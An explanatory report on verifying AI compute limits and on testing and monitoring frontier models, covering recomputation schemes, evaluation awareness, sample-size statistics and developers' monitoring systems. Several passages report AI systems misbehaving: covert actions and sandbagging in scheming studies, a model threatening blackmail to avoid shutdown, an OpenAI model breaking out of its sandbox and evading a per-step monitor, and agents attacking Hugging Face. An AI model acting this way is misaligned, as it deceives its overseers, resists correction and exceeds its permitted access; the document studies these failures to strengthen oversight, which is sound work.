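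The developer cannot rewrite the record afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The design also relies on guards, cameras and sensors to rule out untapped cables and hidden radio links. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, which is how to use the data passing between chips to establish that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install some monitoring devices outside the chips after several months of focused effort. That is plausible for the devices, but they also say many questions remain about the difficulty and cost of using network taps at scale.

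False alarms would cause trouble even if everyone were honest. If a verifier checked 100,000 records a day and one in a million failed because of a hardware fault, it would find an unexplained mismatch about every ten days. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, while accepting every excuse would make cheating easy to hide.

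The verifier can combine these methods by adding up the chips' time, which is called compute accounting. A cluster of 50,000 chips can do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the verifier can confirm that permitted work used 10²⁶ of that, only 6 × 10²⁵ remains, too little for the example run. But two such clusters would have 1.2 × 10²⁶ left between them, so the verifier has to count every site that could take part. The declared work may also differ from what the chips did. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest developer could claim repetition that never happened and use the time for something else.

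Even if all these checks succeeded, they would mainly establish that the chips were doing inference, not that they were serving users. The chips could be generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which is also inference, while another cluster updates the weights. A developer's own agents also run on inference, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. To verify the claim as stated, someone would have to check where the requests came from and what happened to the answers, which means examining records full of customers' data.

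### Shavit's scheme: recomputing a sample of the work

To find out whether a training run followed the rules, a verifier needs to know the data and settings that went into it. Shavit's scheme makes the developer commit to an account of the run and then tests parts of that account by doing the calculations again. It has six steps:

1. **Register the chips.** The directory tells the verifier which chips the developer owns.
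2. **Log snapshots.** At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The developer stores the copy. The firmware keeps a hash of it where the developer can't change it, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. **Keep a transcript.** The developer records everything needed to repeat the run, including the settings, the training data in order, the random starting point and regular checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of this transcript.
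4. **Inspect some chips.** Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the logged hashes. The developer must supply a transcript that accounts for each snapshot.
5. **Recompute.** The developer loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, which both sides have checked and which has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer recorded. It does this for a sample of such segments.
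6. **Check the rules.** Programs on the same cluster measure, for example, the total compute, the share of reinforcement learning or the finished model's test scores. They report only whether the run complied.

The snapshots connect the developer's account to what the chips did. A training run almost completely determines the weights it produces, and there are too many possible combinations of weights for anyone to arrive at the same ones by chance. The developer therefore has to report a training history that produces the logged snapshot. It could make one up, but that may be much harder than handing over the true one.

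Inspectors can catch a large run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer takes the example run to 10²⁶. Every snapshot from the run's last 45 days is then proof of a violation. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a chance of 1 − e⁻⁴·⁵, or about 99%, of logging at least one in that time. If the developer owns 100,000 chips and used 32,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has about a 32% chance of carrying proof, and checking eight chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer owned 3.2 million chips, the run would have used 1% of them, and inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

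Shavit also estimated the inspections needed to cover the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The verifier would often learn of a violation only after the model existed, although it could set a lower threshold to catch runs earlier.

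Testing the transcript takes more computation. If a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer has lied about 100 of them, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. But repeating those 30 segments, or 3% of the run, would occupy almost 1,000 chips for 90 days if the full run used 10²⁶ FLOP, so the trusted cluster would itself be a substantial data centre. If the developer lied about only one segment, the same sample would have a 3% chance of finding it, which matters because a small amount of extra training can sometimes change a model a great deal.

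It is also unclear how reliably recomputation exposes a false transcript. Hardware noise makes even honest repetitions of the same training run differ slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a false transcript may fall within that tolerance. Shavit built on an earlier method for developers to prove ownership of a model, which other researchers found ways to fool. His version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true training history and may use more compute to fake another than the original run took. He left a provably secure method as an open problem.

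One possible defence is to make the developer submit hashes of its training data before the run starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This suits pre-training but not reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data through its own attempts during the run. Shavit noted this limitation in 2023, and developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

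Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to recognise training. Until someone finds one, some chips would need an exemption from logging. The scheme could then show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the developer allowed the verifier to monitor.

### Mechanisms built into chips

Shavit's logging depends on firmware that the developer cannot replace. More ambitious designs put the monitor into hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip. It might record what is in the chip's memory, count the chip's operations or limit which other chips the chip can communicate with. In one version, the processor and the chip sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. Governments could update the rules that the processor applies, and the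 processor could stop the chip from working unless a regulator renewed the chip's licence.

If the hardware were secure enough, the verifier would not need to know where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a processor that sits beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. New AI chips with the same functions would take longer, and they would not make up most of the world's stock until more than a year after production began.

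Leading AI chips already provide some of the components through confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner while the chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it is running. Two parties could use it to run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues see it as a quick way to bring an important part of the world's AI compute under verification. But manufacturers designed these features for commercial customers. Shavit notes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can generally defeat a chip's protections, which is why his scheme still needs inspectors to look for damage.

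Hardware checks face a further problem if the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer. A chip might contain a hidden weakness that its designer's government could use to fake the reports or spy on whoever installs it. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip after production without destroying it. A simpler monitoring device outside the chip avoids part of this difficulty, because older factories can make it and both sides can supervise its production.

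### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to develop each method, given strong political support:

| Method | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | They rarely distinguish AI data centres from other buildings |
| Register of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Owners can leave chips out |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access to the sites |
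| Limits on communication between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Better distributed training could defeat them |
| Power and network patterns | Under 2 years | Inspectors have to see the code first |
| Location checks | 2–4 years | An attacker may extract the chip's key |
| Recomputing sampled work | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the cluster that does it |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | They need new hardware that both sides trust |

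The estimates date from November 2024, but they describe how much work remains, so the passing of two years does not in itself make a method ready. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both built-in and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. All three studies rest more on analysis than on trials of complete systems, and the researchers want verification to succeed, so their caution about the technical methods is more persuasive than their timelines.

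The methods closest to ready mostly check where chips are and how many there are. Recomputation and secure hardware, which could show what a training run contained, need the most development. A government acting in 2027 could count the chips in declared data centres and restrict their connections, but it would have no tested way to confirm what data a run used without seeing the data or trusting the developer.

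### Secrets and costs

Developers have good reason to fear inspectors, because a model's weights may be the most valuable thing they own. States have even more reason if the same data centre does military work. Shavit suggests that owners could remove the storage and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site, so that inspectors never enter the building. Harack and colleagues propose checking the contents of a training run in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where none can read another's data. This data centre would be an exceptionally attractive target because it would hold secrets from every participant.

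Costs depend on how much certainty the verifier demands. In the working draft on network taps, the target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, the 32,000 chips in the example cost $960 million, so the target for the monitoring equipment is under $96 million, and preferably under $10 million. Shavit's scheme adds the expense of a trusted cluster, interruptions for snapshots, and storage for checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. He warns that the strictest possible checks may be self-defeating, because participants are less likely to comply with them.

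Access can replace much of this technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code, training data and logs don't need a FlexHEG to find out what a cluster is doing, but they do need a way to check that the records are real. Rival states are unlikely to give each other this access. A national regulator could require it of a company by law, which would make verification possible sooner and more cheaply, but the regulator would then have to protect the company's secrets as well as the company does.

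## Testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Testers have to run a model to find out whether it can write malware or would lie to its users, because chip counts and compute figures don't show this. They give it questions or scenarios and study its responses, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to fix the model, restrict it or postpone its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators agree that such tests are still far from enough to ensure that models always behave as people intend.

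### How testers build an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal gang with little expertise using a model to break into company networks. The testers can't let the model attack a real company, so they design a substitute task, such as breaking into an imitation network with known weaknesses. They give the model tools and instructions that let it do its best, then score the result, for example by the share of attempts that succeed. A threshold links the score to a decision. For example, the developer might promise to give only vetted security firms access to the model if it breaks into the network in at least 25% of its attempts.

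Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. METR (2024) gives three reasons why testing a model as it stands isn't enough. Someone might retrain it, especially if they have stolen or downloaded the weights. Users will also try many prompts and tools, and some may work better than the testers' own. Finally, the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the testers' particular tasks.

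METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work step by step. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, about 1,000 runs in all. Keeping the sets separate prevents METR from tuning its setup to the tasks it uses to measure the model. Reviewers check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

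An evaluation can be useful without covering every stage. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent 10 business days testing it on five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. Someone who read only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume it had done both.

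### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures whether a model can do something when someone wants it to. The tester explains the goal, supplies the tools and may switch off the model's refusals. A tendency (or "propensity") test measures whether the model does something that nobody asked for, so the tester must leave the choice to the model. A model may be able to break into a server but never do it unprompted, while a weaker model may keep trying and failing. Capability matters most for misuse by criminals, but an overseer needs to know both the capabilities and the tendencies of an agent that works inside a company's systems.

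*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task, in tests by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. OpenAI's o3 model did this in 13% of tests. After OpenAI trained it to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the model might also have become better at recognising tests.

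Such percentages depend heavily on the scenarios researchers choose. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had tried repeatedly to produce blackmail. When the model found a harmless alternative, they changed the scenario to rule it out. For example, when it emailed the chief executive, they added that he was on a plane.

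An AISI report of July 2025 criticised studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to research from the 1970s that credited chimpanzees with sign language. The evaluators replied that searching for shocking cases helps identify real dangers. Their reply is a fair defence of the blackmail study as proof that a model will blackmail someone under some conditions, but the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A control condition would help establish the cause. If the model made the same threat when the emails mentioned no shutdown, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

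### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are a good example of a capability evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is an imitation network for practising attacks.

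The range simulates a company network, where the attacker tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps. The model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the setup as a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, with a common collection of hacking tools. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

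In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done.

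When an attack has many steps, a modest improvement in a model's ability can look sudden. If every step were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of them to complete all 32 in 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% to complete them in 60%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a better early warning than the number of completed attacks, as Opus 4.6 got halfway through on average without ever finishing.

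Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable, a gap as large as three versus six successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The test didn't include the initial break-in. The range also had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have triggered an alarm, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

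### From "it did not fail" to "it is safe to release"

AISI had a positive result to interpret, since a model that completes an attack has shown that it can. A developer that wants to release a model usually has to argue from a negative result, namely that the model did nothing dangerous in testing, so it is safe to release. This inference needs four premises:

1. The test draws out what the model can do.
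2. The tested conditions resemble the conditions of use.
3. The model behaves the same way when someone is testing it.
4. The sample is large enough to reveal the failures that matter.

If one of these premises is false, the model may still be safe, but the test result is no longer good evidence that it is.

### Whether the test draws out the full ability

Time and computing power limit how much of a model's ability testers can draw out. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A tester with three days cannot complete a process that takes METR one to two weeks, so a low score may reflect the lack of time more than the model's ability.

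Tests also become less informative as models improve. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, researchers call the test saturated. It can then show only that the model is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require. AISI had this problem with a separate set of short cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could calculate an estimate only by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate one.

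METR had a similar problem with its time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. On 8 May 2026 it added a notice to its results: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite had 228 tasks when METR (2026) introduced it in January, but only 31 took humans eight hours or longer. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds where it crosses 50%. If the model rarely fails, that point lies beyond most of the data, and small errors can move it a long way. One source of error is uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR (2026) found that correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

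In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Longer tasks postpone saturation but take more human time to calibrate. Even with the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

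Developers can respond to these problems by adding a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires them to allow for the limits of their assessments when they decide which risks to accept, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains. For example, if a developer would restrict a model that succeeds in 25% of attacks, and believes that determined users could double the success rate its testers achieve, it should restrict the model once testers reach 12.5%. This works if the developer can estimate how much ability the testers missed. It can't make that estimate from a saturated test, because the test doesn't show the upper limit of the model's ability.

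Evaluators can also ask to retrain the model or use a version without its usual refusals, which may reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't. They still can't prove that they have found every ability, because someone may later develop a better prompt or scaffold.

### Whether the tested conditions resemble use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that there is more variation when testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and more again when several agents interact. A test with one agent could not have shown how the agents that attacked Hugging Face would behave together.

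The mismatch can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. AISI's undefended network is easier to attack than most real ones. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and less obvious goals. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. This is a good reason not to predict mass automation from a time horizon, but it is less reassuring about attacks. A researcher needs an agent to finish a particular task, while a hacker can try the same attack on a thousand companies and needs only one success.

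Testers can make the conditions more realistic. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. A developer can also take real conversations, remove the model's last reply and have a new model write one. This test covers what users have already asked, but not uses that a new ability will make possible. It is also harder to apply to agents, because an agent's actions change what happens next.

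Because conditions change after a test, AISI has proposed testing models repeatedly over their life cycle, for example when a developer connects a model to web search or outside researchers find a better way to use it. Testers would need time and access for each repeat test.

### Whether the model behaves the same when tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction, so they may not reflect how the model behaves outside the test. In a capability test, a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use what it knows about tests to cheat. In a tendency test, it may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real.

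*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can recognise tests. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asks each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

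These figures overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, since the researchers asked them directly. They would understate it if models concealed what they recognised, which Li and colleagues did not test. The real conversations came from public collections that may differ from any company's actual traffic. Every model judged Claude's replies more typical of real use than other models' replies, so the scores also depended on which model wrote the conversation. Even so, newer models recognise tests well enough that testers can't assume a model is unaware of being tested.

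A model's recognition that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if it changes what the model does. To find out whether it does, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's chain of thought. When they removed its reasoning about being tested, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so an ordinary test would have understated the model's covert behaviour by almost half. In another comparison, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

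Other research found a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. The effect therefore has to be measured for each model, and a high recognition score does not by itself make a tendency test worthless.

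Testers who read a model's chain of thought can miss signs that it recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned being in a test in only 0.8%. In another case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator considered the results unreliable and declined to assess the model's alignment.

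Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, the activations and any controls that the developer uses to make a model less aware that it is being tested. When Anthropic used such controls to suppress the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Testers without those controls would have underestimated how badly the models could behave, which supports the case for richer access. Such access doesn't guarantee accurate results, because suppressing the signals that researchers have found may leave others in place. Li and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish a measure of evaluation awareness alongside their safety results.

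### Whether the sample is large enough

Suppose that a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual way to set an upper bound is to find the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a model completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million customer tasks would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials can't establish that. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million tasks, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

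Complex tests usually have much smaller samples. Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's range in ten attempts, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. A small sample also makes a safety margin less reliable. If the threshold is 12.5%, a model whose true success rate is 25% has a 24% chance of staying below it by succeeding at most once in ten attempts.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks close to its time horizon, succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If 3,000 trials consist of six runs on each of 500 tasks, and the outcome depends entirely on the task, the effective sample size is 500. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million tasks.

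Testers can learn more from a limited sample by concentrating on the situations where failure is most likely. If only one task in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to cause serious harm, 10 million tasks contain 10,000 such opportunities. If all 3,000 clean trials covered such opportunities, the upper bound would be about 10 failures instead of 10,000. But the testers would have to know every kind of situation that can trigger a failure and represent them all in their sample. Before July 2026, for example, OpenAI might not have included an impossible task with an improvised message board.

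How many failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Ten thousand intrusions into other companies' servers would be a disaster, whereas the same number of false claims to have finished a job would annoy customers. When failures are rare but severe, a test that finds none can justify a limited release with close monitoring much more easily than unrestricted access.

### Apollo's case against waiting for the final checkpoint

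All four premises concern a test of the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing at that stage may be too late to detect scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately concealing intentions or abilities from the developer. A scheming model can escape detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing obviously wrong while the developer has effective oversight, and if its reasoning is too opaque for researchers to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

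A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through. An early checkpoint could write openly about deceiving its graders. Later training could then remove the writing without removing the goal behind it, or teach the model to conceal that goal. Evaluators who tested only the final checkpoint would miss the warning they would have found in the earlier one.

Suppose a developer's engineers notice alarming reasoning during training and add examples of nicer-sounding reasoning to correct it. Each correction may be sensible, but repeating the process many times starts to resemble training the model to pass inspection, even if nobody intends that. Apollo therefore proposes reviewing the developer's interventions as well as testing checkpoints and examining the training data. The data would also help to reveal the cause, which matters because a single faulty dataset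 is much easier to fix than a slight reward for deception across hundreds of training tasks.

Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. Scheming could also emerge in a form that nobody can recognise at any stage. Researchers have not yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so they have no confirmed example on which to try their methods. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it a business interest in the conclusion. But earlier tests would be worth having even if the worry about scheming turned out to be wrong, because a model can cause harm before it is finished. Apollo pointed out in September 2026 that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident.

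Testing models during training need not delay their release, which is the usual objection to more testing, because the tests can run alongside the training work. Developers could start by running outside evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints and sharing the results, which would reveal few secrets. Letting evaluators query the checkpoints directly would be more useful, because they could follow up anything strange. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo do this in a pilot project, though only for agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

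### When tests reach real systems

At least two tests affected outside systems in 2026. One led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own testing had also reached real systems. AISI published a report on the problem in August. An evaluation of dangerous abilities can therefore cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

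Some improvements to tests make accidents more likely. Eliciting more of a model's capabilities means giving it stronger tools and switching off its refusals, and realistic conditions may include an internet connection. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Information about one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. When he raised the cost, one AI company suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. That would be cheap and realistic, but the model would be searching other people's software.

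Testers can cut the internet connection and simulate the internet inside the sandbox, but the model may then recognise the test more easily. They can also keep the connection and monitor it closely, with someone ready to stop the run. Either way, they must choose their precautions before they know how capable the model is. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes, monitoring and earlier testing all help, but that it remains hard to build a sandbox that can contain something much smarter than its builders.

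## Monitoring models during training and internal use

No set of tests can include every situation a model will meet, so developers also have to monitor models during training and use. What they observe may contradict the test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the purpose of a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested.

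### What a developer can watch

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Exercises that reward cheating, or examples that teach bad behaviour | There is too much for people to read |
| Rewards | Sudden jumps in the score, which may come from cheating | Real progress also raises the score |
| Checkpoint tests | When a behaviour first appears | They cover only the chosen tasks and moments |
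| Action logs | Commands, opened files and messages | Each action may look harmless on its own |
| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons, sometimes before the model acts | The model may leave out what matters |
| Activations | Internal patterns that researchers associate with misbehaviour | An unfamiliar problem may have an unfamiliar pattern |
| Network traffic | Connections to places the model should not reach | It rarely shows why the model made them |

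During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue the run. An increase suggests that training is rewarding the wrong behaviour, but a decrease is harder to interpret because the model may have either improved or become better at hiding what it does.

Investigators also need records that an agent can't alter. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would also prevent staff from changing them by accident.

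### A model that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, but it also misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, whereas this one often looked for a way around it.

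In one internal test at OpenAI, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries.

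In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. It got past a security check by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A monitor that judged each step separately could have approved them all, so OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor the agent's full sequence of actions, or trajectory.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reads the trajectory and can pause the session. The user then decides whether to continue.

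Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

This is good evidence that limited, closely watched use can expose failures that tests miss. The evidence that the repaired safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI gave no detection rates and tried the safeguards on the kinds of incident it had designed them to catch. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the account by thezvi, warns that a company that keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

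OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The attack had begun in cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during them.

### From an alert to a decision

Three things determine whether monitoring prevents harm:

- **Coverage** is the share of activity that the monitors watch.
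- **Sensitivity** is the share of serious cases they catch within that activity.
- **Response** is what people or automatic systems do about an alert, and how quickly.

Suppose monitors cover 90% of a company's agents and catch 95% of the serious cases of misbehavior among them, and staff act correctly on 80% of those alerts. The company then stops 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68%, of serious cases. The figure would be lower if unmonitored agents misbehaved more often than monitored ones.

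OpenAI has built its current system in layers, with cheap checks first and expensive ones later. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's activations.
2. A second model reads the flagged agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the flagged agent's full history and run code in a sandbox.
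4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says that its monitors detected this in 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

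eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI now uses to carry out the halt. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer produce output. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

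Under these rules, an escape like September's could last up to about 46 minutes if reviewers couldn't decide what the alert meant: 15 minutes to detect it, 30 to review it and 35 seconds to stop the job. The July attack took hours, so a response at this speed might have prevented most of the damage.

The time limit also means that a run now stops by default unless someone resolves the alert. The limit does not help when someone resolves the alert wrongly. For example, the 27 June advice to let the ExploitGym run continue would satisfy the 30-minute rule today.

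Response is weaker outside frontier training. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's alerts in those settings reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and that the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A Friday evening alert might wait until Monday. Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, which can help it investigate an incident and prevent another but may come too late to stop the first.

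### Ten serious cases in ten million

Even a very accurate monitor can bury its reviewers in false alarms if serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million logs a day, of which 10 record something serious. The monitor flags 99% of the serious logs and only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
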